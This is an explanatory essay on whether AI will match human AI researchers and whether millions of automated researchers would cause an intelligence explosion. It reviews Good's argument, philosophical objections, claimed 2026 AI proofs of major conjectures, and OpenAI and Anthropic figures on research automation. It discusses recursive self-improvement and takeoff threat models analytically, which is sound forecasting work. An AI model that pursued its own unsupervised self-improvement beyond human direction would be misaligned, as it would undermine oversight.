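# Will AI match human AI researchers, and would millions of such researchers produce wild superintelligence?

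## The two claims and what they mean

AI research is the work of making better AI systems: choosing questions, designing methods, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. For most of the field's history people did all of it. At the leading AI companies AI now writes most of the code, and many forecasters expect it to take over the rest. Some of them also expect this to lead, perhaps within a few years, to machines that leave human intellect far behind. Their reasoning has five steps:

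1. AI systems learn to do AI research as well as skilled people do.
2. A company runs a great many copies of such a system at once.
3. The copies improve AI faster than human staff could.
4. Each improved system is better at the next round of research, so the gains compound.
5. The result is AI that far surpasses the best humans across nearly all intellectual fields.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, guesses that only "double digits" of top people drive today's biggest innovations, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In step 2, a company that owned an AI as capable as these people could run thousands or millions of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer could run millions or more on the computers it already has, once AI reaches expert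 level at today's running costs.

Sceptics dispute two steps in this chain. Some deny step 1, claiming that AI will not do AI research as well as people do. Others accept step 1 but deny step 5, claiming that even millions of artificial researchers would not produce wildly superintelligent systems. People often merge these two claims into "AI won't take off", but they rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

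### Good's argument of 1965

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The best-known version of the argument is from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. That didn't happen, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

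Good's argument depends on the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if some scarce input holds up the process. Suppose each generation of machine is twice as good at design as the last, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find. Each generation is then smarter than the last, but progress still slows down. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise that would rule this out: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Finding out whether anything like this holds for AI takes measurements that Good had no way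 to make.

The modern chain also starts with a less capable machine than Good's. Good's machine was already far beyond every human at everything, whereas the five steps above begin with AI that merely equals people in one profession. This starting point is much easier to reach, but AI then has further to go, from equalling people to far surpassing them and from AI research to every other field.

Later writers called Good's process "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that now causes a lot of confusion. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, listed its conflicting senses in a July 2026 note. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Claude's developer Anthropic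 of how far AI already does its own development, uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement has been under way for years in the loosest sense, but has not begun in Anthropic's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code, since the loop can run through many AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres. "Feedback loop" is the safer term, because it leaves open how strong the loop is and whether people still take part.

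### How companies build a model

Today's leading systems are large language models, which are networks of many billions of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. Building one starts with pre-training, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluent language.

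The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, which is one reason AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and coding.

Researchers also run many experiments alongside these stages, trying ideas on small models or in short runs before using them in a large training run. Most of the skill is in knowing which small results will hold up at full scale. Once training ends, the company runs the finished model for customers and, increasingly, for its own research.

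All of this uses compute, meaning time on specialised chips in data centres. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for training, for experiments and for running models. The distinction matters because a company that uses more of its chips to run artificial researchers has fewer left for those researchers' experiments.

AI can improve through more hardware or through better software. Software progress means getting more out of the same chips, by way of better algorithms, data and methods. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues take the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at roughly 2.5-fold a year. (It is a narrow gauge, since nobody today wants a GPT-2.) Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study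 of what might follow human-level AI, set software beside the other sources of growth. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. Because the three multiply, the total is

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

or, rounded down, a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the amount of computing that the chips are worth once better algorithms are taken into account. Only the factor of 3 is software. If the stock of chips stopped growing tomorrow, that factor is all that would remain, and artificial researchers would have to push it up a long way to make up for the rest.

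Many of the boldest forecasts concern software because it can improve faster than hardware. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost as soon as it exists, as Chan and colleagues note, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. Rapid, accelerating progress from software alone, with no new chips, is called a "software intelligence explosion".

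### The claim that AI will not match human AI researchers

Whether AI will match human AI researchers depends on what counts as matching them, and definitions differ. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, distinguishes a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, from a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the whole job of the best researcher. The first is easier to achieve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the standard of systems that can replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. Full automation, in the sense relevant to the argument for superintelligence, is close to this standard. It means that AI does every AI research task at least as well as people, and human labour no longer limits progress.

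In its strongest form, the claim is that no machine could ever match human AI researchers. Tests of today's systems cannot establish this, because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. Support would have to come from a mathematical proof or philosophical principle showing that machines cannot do some part of research. Tests can only weaken the claim, because each research task that an AI completes is one fewer candidate for what machines cannot do. Even then, a defender can always point to the tasks that remain.

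A more moderate view is that AI won't match human researchers with present methods. *When AI builds itself* describes how this could be right. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all the current leading models. Anthropic considers such a stall unlikely. *A Bear Case*, a forum essay from 2025, is far more confident of the limit and argues that no known line of improvement will be enough for general intelligence. The methods are probably at fault if the same kinds of failure persist over several model generations while other abilities improve, but probably not if judgement improves along with the rest.

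Even if sceptics are right about present methods, the delay may be short. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new method could spread quickly. Five years passed between the invention of the Transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. His argument covers only the time after somebody has the idea for a new method, and it is much harder to say how long that idea might take.

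The mildest form is "not for decades". This is an ordinary forecast, so trends are direct evidence for or against it, especially the trend in the length of task that AI can finish unaided. Anthropic reports that this length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead extrapolates from compute growth and algorithmic progress, using only eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI R&D is late 2032.

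This form of the claim has held up poorly so far, though trends can change and the last 1% may be the hardest. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that builds training material for AI coders, told Transformer in 2025 that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was managing software tasks that take a person twelve hours. This doesn't count against Erdil's further point that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder.

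### The claim that automation would not be enough

The other kind of sceptic concedes that AI could do a human researcher's whole job, in millions of copies, but doesn't think this would produce wild superintelligence. Reed (2026) takes this position in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI may soon automate AI research but denying that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most of the world's work can't be practised inside a data centre. Reed does not rule out superintelligence, but disputes how fast and by what route it would arrive.

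The outcome could also fail in other ways, which call for different evidence. Progress might never speed up, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the artificial researchers' ability to find them. It might speed up for a while and then run short of something, such as compute for experiments or time for long training runs. Or it might speed up a great deal in AI research but do little for medicine or politics, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a gap between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. Any one of these would be enough to make the sceptic right, unless it came too late to prevent the outcome.

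The answer also depends on what counts as wild superintelligence, which here means AI that vastly surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. A system that equalled a good expert in every field would not qualify either, though it would upend the economy. Genewein and colleagues offer a usable standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Chalmers set a higher standard, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Somebody who finds the mouse comparison absurd might well accept Genewein and colleagues' standard, so two people can disagree about the outcome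 without noticing that they mean different things by superintelligence. Neither standard requires unlimited ability. Genewein and colleagues stress that physics and the difficulty of some computations would still limit a superintelligence.

### Why the two claims are independent

A participant in one online discussion asked whether automating AI research will fail to work, or will work and still not lead to vastly superhuman AI within two years of roughly complete automation. One person who replied chose the second option, because they thought present methods might automate their own research and still fall short of general intelligence. Because of the two-year limit, someone who expects wild superintelligence twenty years after full automation sides with the sceptics on this question, but would side with the believers if it had no deadline.

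Three of the four combinations of belief have defenders, and the fourth nearly does. Reed doubts only the outcome. Erdil, in the Transformer interview, doubted both claims, saying that automated research effort would not by itself drive enormous progress. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, doubts neither and pictures perhaps 100 million human-equivalents working on AI. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum essay, comes close to doubting only automation. It assigns about 80% probability to futures in which today's kind of model either cannot automate its own research or reaches a disappointing end, but it expects a continuous path to superintelligence in the 5% case where current models are already generally intelligent.

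Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the other. If a model passed every test of research skill, we would still know almost nothing about how fast good ideas run out. AI could also take over the research even if someone proved that good ideas run out fast.

The two claims are not fully separate, because AI that does nearly all of the work, with people doing the small remainder, would fall short of full automation but could still speed up research enormously. In most runs of METR's model, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher, and the model doesn't assume the superhuman research judgement that faster forecasts do. Superintelligence could also arrive without automated researchers, and Genewein and colleagues include plain scaling and new methods among the possible routes. So a person could accept both sceptical claims and still expect wild superintelligence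 eventually, but later and with human researchers doing much of the work.

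## Arguments that machines can never do research as people do

A sound proof that no machine could match human researchers would make every trend and benchmark irrelevant. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers have been trying to prove this since 1961, but few AI researchers seem to believe their arguments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers disagreed about when AI would start improving itself but agreed that it could. Many of them already worked on the subject, though, and a proof can be sound even if most researchers reject it.

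### Gödel's theorem

The oldest argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic and construct a sentence in it that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

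The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this against machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces statements of arithmetic applies fixed operations to fixed assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
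4. The person is therefore not that machine, and the same goes for any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and also claimed that consciousness must come from quantum processes.

The trouble is in step 3, because a system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be a model of me, I have to know that I am consistent to see that its sentence is true. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if people are formal systems, they can't prove theirs either. A person can still prove that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The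 Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the consistency objection with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared.

Lucas replied that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert every statement, and people don't. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. A contributor to *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a thread on a logicians' mailing list, names Frege, Church and Quine among the eminent logicians who seriously proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent. Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that some formal system might match all of human mathematical ability yet be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence.

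A machine can also output statements it has not proved. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* argues that a person's intuition that a Gödel sentence is true could come from a mechanical process that looks nothing like a formal proof. A language model can likewise write that such a sentence is true without deriving it from axioms.

So the argument fails, and even if it had worked, it would have had little to do with AI research. Lucas later claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any given machine. That respect is the ability to vouch for its own consistency, and no research job consists of doing that.

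### The difficulty of learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant what Lucas denied, that human thought is a form of computation. Their claim is that nobody could find the right program by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance:

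$$p - \frac{h}{m} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might with probability *p*. If *h* of the *m* possible responses are ones a person might give, a response picked at random has an *h*/*m* chance of being one of them. The probability *p* only has to exceed *h*/*m* by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin can be small as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows. This is a very low standard, and Ingenia doesn't have to meet it every time.

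The theorem is that no method can do this in a reasonable time as situations become more complex. Like most results of its kind, it assumes that certain problems widely believed to be hard really are hard. The proof relies on the difficulty of a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets samples of strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast method, a solver could run it on the puzzle's samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "perfect" if the program beat chance. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

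Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in this proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by a cryptographic function. The contradiction therefore arises only if Ingenia's method works on *all* such patterns. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the scrambled ones, and then it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

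Guerzhoy shows that without this distinction the proof leads to a false conclusion. If "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the mathematics stays the same, but the conclusion becomes that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. Programs have been doing so for over a decade. This is possible because photographs have a lot of structure and the networks have inductive biases, or built-in leanings, that suit that structure. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

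Van Rooij and colleagues thus proved that no learner is fast on every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew in general terms, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, but repairing their proof would require an exact mathematical definition of it, which nobody has.

The low bar is also awkward for the theorem's supporters. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to clear it, and that their likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. But a chatbot that makes mistakes in such a test still does far better than a program that picks strings of characters at random. An AI researcher also doesn't have to behave like a person. If it finds a training method that halves the cost of a model, it doesn't matter whether a human would have found it the same way.

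### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no program, however it is made, can reproduce what a human being does. They are strict materialists and don't appeal to souls. They reason that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model "complex systems" only partially and for limited purposes. They count human beings as complex systems because people are never in equilibrium, always exchange energy and information with their surroundings, and depend on context.

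The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal odds. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

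A single player who wins and loses equally often sees something else:

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the stake, but the typical player has only half a percent of the stake left. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much less tidy way than this. Machine learning keeps errors low on past data, but the usual guarantee that errors will stay low requires new data to follow the same distribution, which they say never happens in human affairs.

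Landgrebe and Smith also answer two common objections. One is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that training may never find the right network. The other is that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. They reply that this would require the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is about copying a brain, which no leading AI company is trying to do. The argument as a whole also depends on a premise they never establish, that a machine has to model the human mind to do the mind's work.

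They also treat the lack of a guarantee that machines will succeed as if it meant that machines will fail. People have no guarantee that the future will resemble their past either, but Landgrebe and Smith insist that people cope with new situations, so coping can't depend on a guarantee. Their argument applies to all of inanimate nature, including the weather, which they count as complex, yet partial models of the weather are good enough to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist and that language models are among them. Whether a partial model could be good enough to do AI research is a practical question that an argument about perfect models doesn't settle.

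### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017) that the limit on machine intelligence lies outside the machine. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He describes a brain as one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and most of that intelligence is stored in civilisation.

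Much of this is right, but it gives little reason to think that AI will be bad at research. A brain or a chip cut off from the world would discover nothing, but an artificial researcher at an AI company is not cut off. It has trained on a large part of civilisation's written record, and it can use the company's code, chips and past results and exchange work with human colleagues. If intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation, AI has acquired a lot of it. Its lack of a body should matter little, because AI research is mostly desk work.

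Chollet also appealed to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers the theorem trivial. According to the theorem, no method beats brute-force search on *random* instances of a problem. Real research problems are not random, so Chollet's argument has much the same gap that Guerzhoy found in the proof about Dr. Ingenia.

Chollet has a separate and stronger argument against explosive growth. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but doubts that it leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument is about diminishing returns and has no bearing on whether AI can do research.

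### The claim that models only recombine what they have seen

The most popular argument, and the vaguest, is that language models learn from existing text and so can only rearrange it, while research needs something new. People who hold this view sometimes call the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021.

The engineer Eric Holloway gave the idea a mathematical form in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a result *Z* depends only on a dataset *X*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about some other quantity *Y* than *X* did:

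$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

Holloway concludes that AI can only lose information. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion, because AI systems add to their data by running code and experiments. The inequality also doesn't limit what a system can deduce from what it already knows. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from axioms that fit on a page, so in Holloway's sense a proof adds no information, whether a human or an AI writes it.

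Landgrebe and Smith make a testable version of the claim. In a paper dated October 9, 2026, they predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that were not in their training material.

Three days earlier OpenAI had released more than 370 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and amounts to a tight limit on how much the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. Three days later, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of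 the famous P≠NP problem. The two proofs give different bounds, so they are separate results.

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checking programs had accepted it. Two of those programs come with their own proof that they can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, since Gödel's work implies that it has to rest on some outside assumption. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through two checkers and found no errors.

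Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. A 940-page draft of a different attempt, by the human mathematician Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the proof, which helps show how original Claude's part was. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he found the right fuller setting to carry them into. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related but easier hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.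 Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge counts this as one of "tens" of such contributions and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but is not persuaded that much follows from it. He objects that it needed extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician, that nobody has yet reported a new technique or concept in it, and that it depended on formal checking that most other fields lack.

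The AI had human guidance on the Riemann proof, so the proof is not evidence that AI can do such work alone. October's results are better evidence. Torres cites a report in Quanta, a science magazine, that most of them came from a single prompt.

Marcus's remark about new concepts is harder to reconcile with what specialists have said. Alpöge calls one of the starting ideas "new and shocking", and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's proof the night it came out. In messages included in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz complains that the paper is horribly written, but says it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones people in the field normally use.

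A defender of the recombination claim can still say that all this is very elaborate recombination, since Alpöge's own plan was to combine two ideas. But if recombination can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, human mathematicians may well be recombining too, and the claim no longer distinguishes people from machines. The claim is false if it is taken to rule out original research.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does not. For now they have a point about the insight. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, itself written with AI help, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will probably need years to distil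 the ideas. This may be a serious loss for mathematicians, but it matters less in AI research, where a training method that nobody understands can still produce a better model.

Marcus's best point is about formal checking. An AI system can use Lean to check with certainty whether a proof works, and can keep trying until one does. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he includes improving AI in that. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. AI research is only partly testable in this way. A computer can measure whether new code runs faster or a small model makes fewer errors, but the measurements are noisy and good ones take a lot of compute. Claude also didn't have to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis was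 worth proving, because mathematicians had settled that long ago. The 2026 proofs show that AI can have original technical ideas, which are part of what AI research needs, but not that it can choose its own questions well.

### "Never" and "not by this method"

Many people who seem to say "never" mean something narrower. According to the summary of the Mindscape episode *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, Chollet thinks language models will never be truly intelligent, but other approaches to AI might be. Marcus writes that *current* AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. Even van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could feasibly get it by learning from data.

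The claim that current methods can't produce machines that do research as people do is much more plausible than the claim that no machine ever will, but the methods keep changing. In 2021 language models mostly predicted text. The systems of 2026 also learn by trial and error, run programs and check their own proofs, so a sceptic could have been right about the older models and still be wrong about these. The claim about current methods is testable only if it specifies something they can't supply. The most serious candidate is research judgement, which is a practical gap rather than a logical barrier.

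The search for a better method may also go faster than it used to, because AI that can't do all of a researcher's job can still write code, run experiments and prove theorems for the people searching.

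## How much of AI companies' research AI already does

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of these figures measure activity, such as the hours AI systems run or the lines of code they write, so it is hard to tell from them how much faster research is going. The best outside check comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

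### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs and start other agents to help. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent use a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. At that price, $600 a day is $150,000 over a 250-day working year.

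OpenAI also added up how long all these agents ran. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's. But running time doesn't measure how much work gets done, because three agents that spend a day on the same wrong idea add three workdays to the total without advancing the research.

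To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests.
5. Analyse experiments and models.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

In January, the largest category of agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of their output.

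OpenAI measured that output in tokens, so planning would look small even if AI did a lot of it. A decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale systems up, so AI's part in planning is probably small.

Some of the more convincing evidence is that researchers at OpenAI now ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams there held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel where people answer them. This evidence covers a narrow kind of help, but it doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

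OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI, because OpenAI's compute also grew a lot, and researchers with more compute can run more experiments even without an agent's help.

### Work with little supervision

How far AI gets before a person has to step in is a better measure of its abilities than how long it runs. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

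OpenAI says it has met a goal it announced in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By OpenAI's definition, the intern is an AI system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself. The definition is also modest, since a person must still define the task and may need to help partway through. Such a system falls far short of the fully automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

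Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some background text and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally take two to three days.

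The two companies' success rates aren't comparable because their staff delegate different tasks. Even within one company, the rate rises as engineers learn which tasks Claude is good at and falls as they delegate more ambitious ones.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader figure, the share of the company's research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision. This share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

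Of all the companies' figures, this one comes closest to showing whether AI can do a researcher's job. It is much lower than the share of code that Claude writes because Claude can write all the code for a project without leading it, if a person decides every step. The figure rose 25 percentage points in five months, which is very fast, but the other 74% may well contain the hardest work, so it would be risky to assume that the rise will continue to 100%.

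### What eight times as much code is worth

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the true gain might be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies the code by eight and does nothing for the other half, a standard economic formula gives

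$$8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

so each researcher gets a bit less than three times as much done. This formula, called Cobb-Douglas, assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other assumptions, and the answer hardly changed:

| How well code can replace other research work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time then spent on code | Gain in total output |
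|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers have little use for more of it. They would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely quick, and in that case they would also have a lot of time left for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they would spend most of the day on it, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects nearly cancel out. (This is partly luck, since they cancel best when the rise is about 7.4-fold.)

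Suppose every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as much time to think, so they could use only twice as much code. They are producing eight times as much, so either human thought is not such a strict bottleneck or much of the new code contributes little to the research.

The second possibility is a real problem. Kwa gives three reasons why a line of code may be worth less than it used to be:

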